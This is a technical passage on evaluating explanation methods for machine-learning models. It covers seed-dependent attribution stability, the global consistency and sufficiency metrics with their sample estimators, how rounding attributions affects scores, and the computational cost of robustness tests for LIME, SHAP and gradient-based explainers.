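The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can't change by more than its input does. Using one improved ReCo for every explainer except Grad-CAM++, at similar accuracy. The smoothness constraint may not explain all of the improvement, because this network was also much shallower than ResNet-18. Fel and colleagues warn that MeGe is inflated for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, because both multiply by the image, which is the same for all five models.

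### A hundred equally accurate language models

Whereas Fel and colleagues changed the training data, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) changed only the random seed. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, they fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to tell news reports from opinion pieces. The seed controlled the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training articles and which neurons were switched off at each training step. They kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used only texts on which all 100 made the same prediction. They then scored each word using layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no randomness.

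Bogaert and colleagues considered two ways to measure agreement. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variance between words in the average explanation by the average variance of each word's score across models. The alternative correlates each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models. Suppose two models score four words (3, 5, 7, 9) and (−1, 1, 3, 5). Both rank the words in the same order, and each correlates perfectly with the average of the two. Swapping the models' scores for the second and fourth words gives (3, 1, 7, 5) and (−1, 5, 3, 9). This leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged but lowers the mean correlation with that average from 1 to 0.73. Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation, together with box plots that show which words vary.

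Correlation with the average attribution across models overstates how well individual models agree. Suppose half of the models assign all the relevance to one word of a long text and the other half assign it all to another word. Attributions from different halves don't overlap, yet each model's attribution still correlates at about 0.7 with the average. In general, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to only about 0.5 between two typical models.

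The seed had a large effect. For one text, Bogaert and colleagues kept the seven highest-scoring words from each model's explanation. The 100 models together used just ten different words when training had adjusted only the final layer, but most words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven when training had adjusted the whole network. An earlier paper from the group, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), tested a simpler model based on linguistic features, which was meant to give more stable explanations but was less accurate than CamemBERT.

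In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) investigated what makes explanations depend on the training seed. They began with ten-word English sentences that contain "John" in one class and "James" in the other. Explanations from 100 models agreed almost perfectly and highlighted the name. Shuffling the words lowered the agreement slightly. Replacing "James" with a random word lowered it more, because the second class no longer had a word of its own, and the correlation for that class's sentences fell to around 0.7.

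Agreement varied most with the task, differing significantly between classifying abstracts as astrophysics or number theory and classifying French articles as news or opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts are easier to classify because the two fields have distinct vocabularies. But the abstracts are also in another language and less than half as long, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

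### When the models really differ

When explanations differ between retrained models, the explainer may be correctly showing that the models rely on different features. Lin and colleagues constructed two logistic regressions that made identical predictions from different features, and retraining can produce such a pair by chance. For example, if a bank's files contain both total debt and monthly repayment, which rise and fall together, a model trained with one seed may rely on debt and a model trained with another on repayment, in which case their explanations should differ.

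The refused applicant still has reason to care, because the grounds given in the letter, though true, would have been different if the bank had trained its model with another random seed. This dependence on the seed comes from how the bank chose its model, and a better explainer wouldn't change it.

A developer can test whether a disagreement is real by changing one feature and checking both models' scores. If changing debt affects the first model's score but not the second's, the models do use different features. The test needs care, because changing debt without changing repayments creates an applicant unlike any in the data.

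For the sentences without "John", the disagreement comes more from the explainer than from the models. All the models can solve that task with one rule, the absence of a name, but relevance propagation can only score words that are present. It therefore spreads relevance over words that don't matter, and the spread differs slightly between models. The choice of explainer can also change which model looks more stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three chest X-ray networks that all classify almost perfectly. Explanations are most stable for InceptionV3 under the heatmap method LayerCAM, but for DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++.

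## Global consistency

In the loan example, the bank gave debt and missed payments as its reasons both to an applicant it refused and to another it approved. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, look for this kind of conflict. They collect all the inputs that receive the same explanation and ask how often the model also gives them the same prediction. (*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses "consistency" for a comparison between retrained models, like the one behind ReCo.)

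### Local and global consistency

Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label and $e(x)$ for the explanation, which may be the whole attribution vector or a shortened version of it. For any explanation $\pi$, let $C_\pi$ be the set of inputs that receive it. The local consistency of an input $x$ with $e(x) = \pi$ is the probability that another input from the same set has the same label:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \in_\mu C_\pi}\bigl(f(x') = f(x)\bigr)$$

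Here $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs that occur in practice, and $x'$ is a random draw from that distribution restricted to $C_\pi$. Global consistency is the average over all inputs:

$$m^c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[m^c(x)\bigr]$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For a stochastic explainer, Dasgupta and colleagues fix one random seed, so the score does not measure variation between runs.

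Suppose the bank has only ten applicants. It gives six the explanation "debt above 15", refusing five of them (label A) and approving one (label B). It gives the other four the explanation "no missed payments" and approves them all.

| Explanation | Label | Applicants | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 15 | A (refused) | 5 | 5/6 |
| Debt above 15 | B (approved) | 1 | 1/6 |
| No missed payments | B (approved) | 4 | 1 |

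Global consistency is $(5 \times 5/6 + 1 \times 1/6 + 4 \times 1)/10 = 0.83$.

This number is also the accuracy of a guessing game. A player sees only the explanation, picks a random applicant from among those who received it, and guesses that applicant's label. Dasgupta and colleagues call this strategy the Gibbs decoder, and global consistency is exactly the share of guesses it gets right. A smarter player would always guess the most common label for each explanation and would be wrong only about the approved applicant with high debt, for an accuracy of 0.90. If $E_O$ is the error rate of the smarter player and $E_G$ that of the Gibbs decoder, then

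$$E_O \le E_G \le 2E_O$$

In the example, the two error rates are 0.10 and 0.17. A consistency of 0.83 therefore guarantees that the best guesser is right between 83% and about 92% of the time.

The guessing game also gives a lower limit of 0.5 on true global consistency for a model with two labels. If a share $p$ of the inputs with a given explanation have one label and the rest have the other, the Gibbs decoder is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below 0.5. Published estimates are nevertheless often lower.

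### Sufficiency

Consistency covers only the inputs that received a given explanation, while sufficiency covers every input to which that explanation applies. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a landscape photograph as savannah because it "contains a zebra". Another photograph may also contain a zebra but receive the explanation "contains a baobab tree". Sufficiency requires the two photographs to have the same label, but consistency does not, because their explanations differ.

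Write $A(x', \pi)$ if the property $\pi$ holds for $x'$. The local sufficiency of $x$ is then

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \,\bigm|\, A(x', e(x))\bigr)$$

and global sufficiency is its average over all inputs. Suppose two of the four applicants with no missed payments also have debts above 15. "Debt above 15" now applies to eight applicants, of whom the bank refused five and approved three. If everyone who received that explanation has missed a payment, "no missed payments" still applies only to its own four. Global sufficiency is $(5 \times 5/8 + 1 \times 3/8 + 4 \times 1)/10 = 0.75$, lower than the consistency of 0.83.

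The difference shows up on real data too. Anchors is an explainer that returns a rule, with a setting for how precise the rule has to be. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult census data, for whom the model predicted an income of at most $50,000:

| Rule | Records that received it | Consistency | Records it applies to | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education score at most 9 | 2,364 | 1.00 | 7,438 | 0.95 |
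| The same, plus no capital gain and a census weight of at most 116,736 | 53 | 1.00 | 1,690 | 0.98 |

The longer rule comes from the stricter setting. It predicts the label slightly better wherever it applies, but far fewer people receive it.

For a decision tree that explains each prediction with the path to its leaf, consistency and sufficiency are equal, because each path applies only to the inputs in its own leaf. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a sufficiency-type measure called local relevance, which is the probability that a random input gets the same label as $x$, given that it has the same values as $x$ on a chosen set of features. For example, if income largely decides the outcome, applicants with the same income will usually get the same decision, whatever their age.

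Sufficiency is hard to apply to feature attributions. We can check whether any applicant has a debt above 15, but nothing determines whether "+0.12 for income, −0.16 for debt" applies to somebody else. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore judge attribution methods by consistency alone. The toolkit Quantus nevertheless offers a sufficiency score for attributions, which uses a distance threshold of 0.6 by default. Its PyPI page describes the score as the extent to which similar explanations have the same prediction label. This is closer to consistency with some tolerance than to the original sufficiency, which doesn't depend on the other input's explanation.

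### Faithfulness or robustness?

Dasgupta and colleagues present consistency and sufficiency as measures of faithfulness and treat robustness as a separate property. They reason that an explanation that captures what led to a prediction should be enough to predict the label. DFKI's catalogue follows them in listing the measure among tests of whether the explanation alone predicts the outcome.

Quantus classifies consistency under robustness instead. That doesn't fit the toolkit's own description of robustness as resistance to input changes, since the consistency test doesn't perturb the input. But the test is related to robustness because it measures roughly the converse of what the Lipschitz and sensitivity tests measure. It makes sense to report them together because an explainer can pass one and fail the other. For example, an explainer that gives every input the same explanation passes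 the Lipschitz and sensitivity tests but fails the consistency test.

The Quantus documentation correctly defines consistency as the probability that labels agree, but it wrongly marks lower scores as better, so a user who relies on that marking would choose the least consistent explainer.

### Why SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not

Exact SHAP values sum to the model's score minus the background score, so two applicants with identical attributions have identical scores and get the same decision. Global consistency is therefore 1 for any model. By the same argument, Integrated Gradients is perfectly consistent if it uses the same baseline for every input and computes the integral exactly.

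Shortening an explanation breaks the guarantee that its attributions add up to the right total, because a letter that lists only two reasons leaves out numbers the reader would need to check the sum. A correct total is also weak evidence that the individual attributions are correct. KernelSHAP forces even its sampled estimates to have the right total, so they add up exactly even when sampling error has given credit to the wrong features.

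LIME has no such constraint on its total, so it can give the same explanation for inputs with different labels. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with a two-feature model that predicts class 1 if both features have the same sign and class 0 otherwise. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels, but LIME gives the second feature a weight of 0.44 and the first a weight of zero in both cases. The weights match because LIME here explains the probability of whichever class the model predicted, and a positive second feature makes class 1 likely near (2.5, 0.5) and class 0 likely near (−2.5, 0.5).

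The example is less favourable to SHAP than it looks. If the background data are spread evenly over all combinations of signs and SHAP, like LIME, explains the predicted class, its exact attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both inputs. The explained probability is 1 in both cases, but for different classes. SHAP's guarantee therefore holds only if it always explains the same output, such as the approval score, or explains all the classes. If LIME explained class 1 both times, its weight for the second feature would be 0.44 for one input and −0.44 for the other, and the conflict would disappear.

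Dasgupta and colleagues point out that LIME can also fail when it explains a fixed output, because inputs that it simplifies to the same form may have different labels. For example, if LIME sorts incomes into bins and the bank's cut-off falls inside one, two applicants in that bin can get the same explanation but opposite decisions.

Plain gradients are worse for the loan model, because every applicant has the same gradient. If the bank approves 70% of applicants, global consistency is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, the same as a player would get by ignoring the explanation and using the same guessing strategy. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a gradient determines a function only up to an additive constant, and conclude that a complete explanation must include this offset. For the loan model, the offset would have to be the applicant's own score, since the intercept is 0.30 for everybody and wouldn't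 help. Including the score would make the explanation consistent, but only because the score reveals the model's decision.

Another way to guarantee consistency is to compute the prediction from the explanation. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) does this to predict the effect of a treatment on an individual patient. The system writes a rule that describes the patient and retrieves all the records in a database that satisfy the rule. Its prediction is the difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients in those records. If two patients have the same rule, the system retrieves the same records for both and so makes the same prediction. It is slightly less accurate than the best black-box models.

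Consistency doesn't make a prediction accurate. Wu and colleagues give an example that uses satellite images to predict how much economic aid would help two regions. A Causal Forest, a tree-based model that they class as self-interpretable, gives both regions the same explanation and the same predicted effect, 3.97, but the true effect for one of them is 4.25.

### Estimating consistency from a sample

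For most explainers there is no proof to rely on, and an experimenter has only a sample of $n$ inputs with their labels and explanations. Let $N_\pi$ be the number of sampled inputs that received explanation $\pi$, and $N_{\pi,y}$ the number of those with label $y$. The estimator is

$$\hat M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl(N_{e(x_i)} > 1\bigr)\,\frac{N_{e(x_i),f(x_i)} - 1}{N_{e(x_i)} - 1}$$

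For each input, the fraction is the share of the *other* inputs with the same explanation that also have the same label. Subtracting 1 from both counts excludes the input itself. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so an explanation that occurs only once adds nothing to the estimate.

If the ten applicants are a sample from a larger population, each is compared only with the others in the same group. In the high-debt group, each of the five refused applicants has the same outcome as four of the five others, and the approved applicant has the same outcome as none. In the other group, each of the four applicants has the same outcome as all three others. The estimate is $(5 \times 4/5 + 0 + 4 \times 1)/10 = 0.80$, compared with 0.83 when the ten are the whole population.

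Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the estimator's mean squared error. With $p(\pi)$ for the share of the population that receives explanation $\pi$, the limit for consistency is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat M - m^c)^2\bigr] \le \frac{4}{n} + \Bigl(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)\,p(\pi)}\Bigr)^2$$

The term $4/n$ limits the random variation between samples. The sum in brackets limits the bias, which is always downwards because explanations that occur only once count as 0. With 100 equally common explanations, the sum is 0.37 for a sample of 101 inputs and 0.007 for a sample of 501. The sample therefore has to be several times as large as the number of different explanations.

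They state the same theorem for sufficiency, with the share of inputs to which $\pi$ applies in the exponent, but their proof wrongly assumes that replacing one sampled input changes the estimate by at most $4/n$. This is true for consistency, since each input belongs to only one group. For sufficiency, many people's explanations can apply to a single input, so replacing that input can change the estimate by more. Suppose the model gives everybody the same label, and each person's explanation applies only to that person and to a rare type of applicant who makes up $1/n$ of the population. True sufficiency is 1, but the estimate is close to 1 if the sample includes the rare type and 0 if it doesn't. About 37% of large samples don't include it, so the mean squared error is about 0.37, above the theorem's bound of about 0.14.

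### When every explanation is unique

Attributions are usually long decimal numbers, so two inputs rarely share a vector exactly. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that consistency can then be impossible to check. They take a model that gives half of an infinite set of inputs one label and half the other, and construct two explainers:

- One explainer gives every input its own explanation. Each input agrees with itself, so global consistency is 1.
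- The other explainer pairs each input with an input of the opposite label and gives both the same explanation. Global consistency is 0.5.

With probability 1, a finite sample contains no complete pair, so all the explanations in it are different, whichever explainer is used. The estimator then returns 0 for both explainers, and more sampling can't show which one produced the explanations. An estimate near 0 therefore means that too few inputs shared an explanation, not that the explanations were misleading.

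*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for explanations that approximate the model within a small region around an input. An auditor wants to know how well each approximation matches the model in its region, but sees only a list of inputs with their decisions and explanations. In typical high-dimensional data, each region is so small that the list contains too few other inputs from it, which makes the audit impossible. Larger regions would make the audit feasible.

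For continuous attributions, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a Lipschitz assumption might help. If similar inputs have similar attributions, the explanations in the sample provide some information about those outside it. The paper leaves the design of an estimator that uses this assumption as an open problem.

### Rounding the attributions

Their practical remedy is to treat nearly identical explanations as identical, either by allowing a small distance between two explanations or by converting each explanation into a coarser form. In 2022, they tested the conversion on gradient-boosted trees and six tabular datasets, using five coarser forms: attributions rounded down to two decimal places, attributions rounded down to one decimal place, the signs of all attributions, the ranking of the features, and the signs of only the five largest attributions.

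These are the results for the Adult census data, averaged over five repetitions. The "distinct" columns give the number of different explanations divided by the number of records.

| Form of the explanation | SHAP consistency | SHAP distinct | LIME consistency | LIME distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two decimals | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One decimal | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
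| Signs | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Ranking | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Signs of the top five | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

(Dasgupta and colleagues describe the "distinct" figure as the share of records with a unique explanation. That can't be right, because SHAP's rankings would then score at most 0.11, since 89% of the records would contribute nothing.)

SHAP's unrounded score of 0.02 is far too low, since exact SHAP values for a fixed output have a true consistency of 1. Rounding to one decimal raises the estimate to 0.95 because many more records share an explanation. Ranking the features raises it only to 0.15. The 14 features have about 87 billion possible orders, and the data contain 89 different ones for every 100 records. At least 78 of those 100 records therefore have an order that no other record has, so the estimate can't exceed 0.22, however well the order predicts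 the label. The low score for rankings is mostly a result of this limit and doesn't show that they are poor explanations.

Rounding also changes the quantity that the experimenter is trying to estimate. Consider two applicants with one missed payment each:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Attributions | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 52 | 18 | 5 | +0.12, −0.16, 0, 0 | 0.46 | Refused |
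| Two | 58 | 16 | 7 | +0.18, −0.12, +0.04, 0 | 0.60 | Approved |

Rounding down to one decimal turns both attributions into (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0), so the two applicants now have the same explanation but different decisions. Coarser rounding lets the estimator compare more inputs, but it can create conflicts that the original explanations didn't have. If the bank reports scores out of 100, the same attributions become (12, −16, 0, 0) and (18, −12, 4, 0), and rounding to one decimal no longer makes them identical.

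A consistency score for attributions therefore depends on both the explainer and the rounding. On the Adult data, SHAP scores higher than LIME (0.95 to 0.77) when attributions are rounded to one decimal, but lower (0.68 to 0.77) when only their signs are kept. LIME's scores had standard deviations of up to 0.08 across repetitions, so its lead with signs is less certain. Its 0.77 with one decimal is also questionable, because so few different explanations remain that nearly everyone shares one with a large group.

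No single form works best on every dataset. Rounding to one decimal gave SHAP its highest score on four of the six datasets, including 0.93 on bank marketing. On the Avila data, it gave only 0.05, while using signs gave 0.71. On the chess data, rounding to one decimal left every explanation unique and gave a score of 0.00, and the signs of the top five features gave the best score, 0.35. Dasgupta and colleagues advise trying several forms, which is sensible for getting an estimate at all, but picking the best score for each explainer separately would make a comparison meaningless. It is necessary to use the same form for every explainer and to name it in the report.

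The defaults in Quantus show how easily users can overlook a choice. The toolkit can compare explanations by rounded values, rankings, signs or the signs of the top features, and it uses the last of these by default. But its consistency metric also takes absolute values by default, which makes every nonzero sign positive and leaves only the list of top features. With a list of one feature, the applicant refused because of high debt and the one approved because of low debt would count as having the same explanation, since debt has the largest attribution for both.

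### Four ways to highlight a movie review

Dasgupta and colleagues also tried their estimator on explanations of known quality. They trained a linear model to classify 10,433 movie reviews as positive or negative from the words they contain, and compared four explainers that highlight words. Top Coefficient uses its knowledge of the model to pick the word with the largest coefficient. Anchors has access only to the model's predictions. First Word always highlights the first word of the review, and All Words highlights the entire text. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews:

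| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Distinct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The top three are in the order one would hope for. Rare explanations alone are unlikely to account for this order, because Top Coefficient has the largest share of distinct explanations of the three, which should have lowered its score.

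The estimated values are too low. With two labels, true consistency is at least 0.5, so First Word's 0.37 must partly reflect opening words that occur only once in a sample. All Words has a true value of 1 on both measures, but the estimator returns 0 because no two sampled reviews are identical. Sufficiency estimates are less affected because a highlighted word can also occur in reviews where the explainer highlighted something else, which gives the estimator more reviews to compare.

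### A different population changes the winner

Global consistency depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose explanations ignore special cases such as marsupials. Ignoring marsupials might be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

To test this on the Adult data, they randomly split the test records into two groups, using different odds for people earning above and below $50,000 a year. About 90% of one group were lower earners, and the other was almost evenly split. They compared Anchors, SHAP and LIME with values to one decimal place, and DiCE with only the direction of each feature's change. Anchors was the most consistent in the mostly lower-earning group (0.934), and SHAP was the most consistent in the balanced group (0.885). The model was the same for both groups, so a bank that chose its explainer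 using last year's applicants could find that another is more consistent for this year's.

The two winning scores are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. If the model's predictions have roughly the same proportions as the true incomes, giving every record the same explanation would score $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ in the mostly lower-earning group but only 0.50 in the balanced one. Anchors beat the first baseline by about 0.11, and SHAP beat the second by about 0.39. SHAP's explanations in the balanced group were therefore much more informative about the prediction, even though their score was lower.

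## What the measurements cost and how accurate they are

A bank that checks its explainer on each year's applicants has to repeat the measurement each year, and most of the expense is running the model. The number of model calls is

$$\text{cost} = \text{inputs tested} \times \text{explanations per input} \times \text{model calls per explanation}$$

The last factor differs most between explainers. By default, LIME runs the model on 5,000 random inputs for each explanation. The plain gradient needs one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the derivatives. Integrated Gradients does the same at every point along its path.

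### Counting model calls

At 5,000 model calls per LIME explanation, the 40-step search that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for the local Lipschitz estimate takes 200,000 calls for a single input, plus 5,000 for the original explanation. Amparore and colleagues reran LIME 50 times on each of 100 records, which takes 25 million calls for one classifier on one dataset. Their six classifiers and four datasets bring the total to 600 million for each value of $K$. Agarwal and colleagues explained 100 records and 50 perturbed copies of each, which takes LIME $100 \times 51 \times 5{,}000 = 25.5$ million calls.

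The table applies the formula to each kind of test. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients (with 50 points), one unit is a forward and a backward pass.

| Test | Inputs | Explanations per input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, 40-step search | 100 | 41 | 4,100 | 205,000 | 20.5 million |
| Lipschitz, neighbours from the dataset | 600 | 1 | 600 | 30,000 | 3 million |
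| Max-sensitivity, 10 perturbations | 100 | 11 | 1,100 | 55,000 | 5.5 million |
| Relative stability, 50 perturbations | 100 | 51 | 5,100 | 255,000 | 25.5 million |
| Reiteration similarity, 50 runs | 100 | 50 | Not needed | Not needed | 25 million |
| Global consistency | 4,300 | 1 | 4,300 | 215,000 | 21.5 million |

If a model takes a millisecond per call and handles one input at a time, 25.5 million calls take about seven hours. The gradient version of the same test takes well under a minute. KernelSHAP can require much more computation than LIME because it runs the model once for every combination of feature subset and background record. With 5,000 subsets and 100 background records, one explanation requires 500,000 calls.

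The formula leaves out the time needed to train models and, in some searches, to choose each new trial. Tests that compare retrained models have to train them first, and Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned 200 language models before they compared any explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a 200-step search too computationally demanding for a whole set of 224 × 224 photographs. For the plain gradient, searching 100 of them would take 20,000 forward and backward passes, which a graphics processor can do in minutes. The bottleneck was probably the Bayesian optimiser, which had to choose each new trial in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

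### Global consistency needs more inputs

Global consistency needs only one explanation per input, but the sample has to grow with the number of possible explanations. From their error bound, Dasgupta and colleagues derive a sample size that guarantees a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ when there are $k$ possible explanations:

$$n \ge k \cdot \frac{12}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

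For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this comes to 408 inputs per possible explanation, or about 26,000 inputs for 64 explanations and 836,000 for 2,048. Those 836,000 inputs are 17 times the size of the Adult census dataset, and explaining that many records with LIME would take about 4.2 billion model calls. The guarantee is also weak, because a mean squared error of 0.1 allows a typical error of 0.32, while true consistency for two labels can only lie between 0.5 and 1.

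Fortunately, the formula is far too pessimistic. The error bound behind it is $4/n$ plus the square of the bias, and with $k$ explanations the bias can't exceed $k/(e(n-1))$, however common or rare each explanation is. (Here $e$ is the number 2.718.) Solving for $n$ directly gives much smaller samples:

| Possible explanations | Published formula, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Error bound solved directly, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Solved directly, typical error 0.05 |
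|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 26,000 | 100 | 1,700 |
| 2,048 | 836,000 | 2,400 | 16,000 |

An experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues agrees better with the smaller numbers. They trained decision trees of six sizes on the Adult data and used each tree as its own explanation, so true consistency was exactly 1. The estimate for the 64-leaf tree was accurate with very few records, but the estimate for the 2,048-leaf tree took 4,300 records to reach 0.9. If records were equally likely to fall in each of the 2,048 leaves, about 12% of the 4,300 would be alone in their leaf and count as zero, giving an estimate of 0.88.

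It would help if researchers reported the share of inputs whose explanation occurs only once in the sample. Adding this share to the estimate gives the score the sample would have if each of those inputs agreed with the inputs outside the sample that have the same explanation. For the large tree, the estimate is 0.9 and the sum is 1. For unrounded attributions, they are often close to 0 and 1, which would show readers that the sample gives almost no information about the score.

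### Why random search misses the worst case

Max-sensitivity, the Lipschitz estimate and relative stability all require a maximum over a neighbourhood, which researchers usually estimate from random perturbations. This is still normal practice. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) samples at random within a radius, and *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, adds uniform random noise to the input and keeps the largest change.

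Suppose an explanation responds to only one direction $w$ of length 1, so that a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $c\,|w \cdot \delta|$. Within a radius $r$, the largest possible change is $cr$, reached by moving straight along $w$. A random perturbation in $d$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along $w$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $d$ is 150,528 and $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.26%. The best of 50 random perturbations changes the explanation about two and a half times as much as a typical one, which is still under 1% of the largest possible change.

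The table gives the share of the true maximum that the best random perturbation typically finds, for perturbations spread evenly over the ball:

| Input | 10 perturbations | 50 perturbations | 1,000 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 52% | 66% | 81% |
| Digit image, 784 pixels | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| Colour image, 150,528 values | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Fifty perturbations give a usable estimate for an input with ten features. For an image, using more perturbations hardly improves the estimate, because finding even half of the maximum by chance would take a number of perturbations more than 9,000 digits long.

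This example is close to the worst case. If the explanation responds equally to $m$ directions instead of one, a random perturbation reaches about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the maximum, and if it responds equally to all directions, a single perturbation of full length reaches the maximum. The result also depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. When the noise changes every pixel independently by up to $r$, as in *DocXEval*, the best of 50 perturbations reaches about 98% of the maximum if the explanation depends on only one pixel, but about 0.4% if it depends equally on all 150,528 values.

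A directed search can do much better, but only if the experimenter can find the right direction. Finding it by changing one value at a time would take 150,528 explanations per image. If the explainer is differentiable, the experimenter can compute the direction instead, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their attacks. No comparably efficient method exists for LIME on images, so its worst case remains mostly unknown.

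### Comparing explainers on unequal budgets

A search with more trials finds a larger maximum, so an explainer tested with more trials looks less stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 200 trials for most explainers and 40 for LIME and SHAP. Their search was directed, but random search shows the size of the effect. In the one-direction example with ten features, 40 random perturbations typically reach 65% of the maximum and 200 reach 75%, so two equally stable explainers would get scores about 15% apart. For the colour image, the scores would be about 23% apart.

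Giving every explainer the same number of trials removes this bias but leaves a worse one. Suppose explainer A responds to only one direction in the image and can change by as much as 1, while explainer B responds equally to all directions and never changes by more than 0.1. Fifty random perturbations give A a score of about 0.006 and B a score of 0.1. A looks 16 times as stable as B, although its worst-case change is ten times as large.

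For a deterministic explainer, the sampled maximum can underestimate the true maximum but can't exceed it. A high value therefore proves instability, while a low value may mean that the search failed to find it. For a stochastic explainer, variation between reruns can also make the sampled maximum too high.

Averages don't have this problem. In the same image example, 50 perturbations give an estimate of average sensitivity with a standard error of about 11%, and that error would be nearly the same for an image with a hundred times as many pixels. But the average sensitivity here is only about 0.2% of the maximum.

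Reiteration similarity is also a mean, so it can be estimated with fewer runs. An explainer that returns a completely different list in one run out of nine scores 0.80. The standard error of that estimate for one record is about 0.07 with 50 runs and 0.16 with ten. Averaged over 100 such records, these errors shrink to 0.007 and 0.016, so ten runs per record would have been enough to compare averages. When records differ in stability, it is usually better to use the saved runs on more records. The 50 runs are useful when the aim is to judge a particular applicant's explanation.

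### Measured running times

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used H100 graphics processors to time explainers and Quantus metrics for classifiers of satellite and aerial images. LIME took 28.63 seconds per explanation, about 75 times as long as layer-wise relevance propagation, which took 0.38 seconds. Metrics that generate new explanations, such as average sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, took several seconds, while those that apply a formula to a finished explanation took less than 0.2 seconds.

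The "several seconds" figure can only apply to fast explainers, since a single new LIME explanation takes longer than that. At the measured speeds, relevance propagation takes about four seconds to explain an image and ten perturbed copies, while LIME takes more than five minutes. For the 1,024 test images that Klotz and colleagues drew from each dataset, the total is just over an hour for relevance propagation and nearly four days for LIME.

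They also tested whether the metrics were reliable by disturbing the inputs or the model and checking how the scores changed. This again multiplies the computation needed. They drew 512 images and repeated the scoring with five disturbances in each of three rounds, so each type of disturbance needed 15 new scores per image.

*CLIP-QDA* (2023) reports explanation times for a classifier that first scores an image on human-readable concepts and then predicts from those scores. SHAP took between 2.5 and 3.3 times as long as LIME on four test sets. The classifier also has its own explanation method, which uses a formula instead of sampling. On a small dataset of cats, dogs and cars, this method took 3 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 77 for LIME and 257 for SHAP. On PASCAL-Part it was not much faster than LIME, taking 2,341 seconds compared with 2,857, because the formula takes longer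 to compute as the number of concepts and classes grows.

### Shortcuts and what they give up

Reducing the computation needed for each explanation saves the most. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explainers on photographs, 3D medical scans and point clouds. They used 20 metrics, six of them for robustness, and scored 50 inputs for each of 7,560 combinations of dataset, model, explainer and metric. With their settings, the robustness metrics require roughly 90,000 new LIME explanations, which would take 450 million model calls at 5,000 calls each. They cut LIME and KernelSHAP to ten samples per explanation, which reduces the total for LIME to less than a million calls.

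For photographs, Klein and colleagues also replaced superpixels with a fixed grid of 196 square patches, because recomputing superpixels for every perturbed image would have taken too long. The patches do not follow the outlines of objects, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that results for LIME and KernelSHAP depend strongly on how well the patches suit the image.

Ten samples are far too few to determine 196 weights. Klein and colleagues fitted the weights with lasso regression, which can give nonzero weights to no more features than it has samples. Each explanation can therefore include at most ten patches, and those patches are likely to change with a new random draw. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked in the last two places on five of the six robustness metrics. Klein and colleagues conclude that both are very unstable and advise against using them for high-dimensional data.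 That may be good advice for anyone limited to ten samples, but much of the measured instability is probably sampling noise caused by using so few. They checked whether other explainer settings would change the rankings, but only for the five top-ranked methods.

Cutting the number of perturbations is just as common. For images, Klein and colleagues used five for the local Lipschitz estimate and ten for max-sensitivity and relative stability. In the one-direction example, the largest change found with five perturbations is about 0.4% of the maximum, and with ten about 0.5%. The resulting scores are closer to the typical change than to the worst case, so reporting the mean would be clearer.

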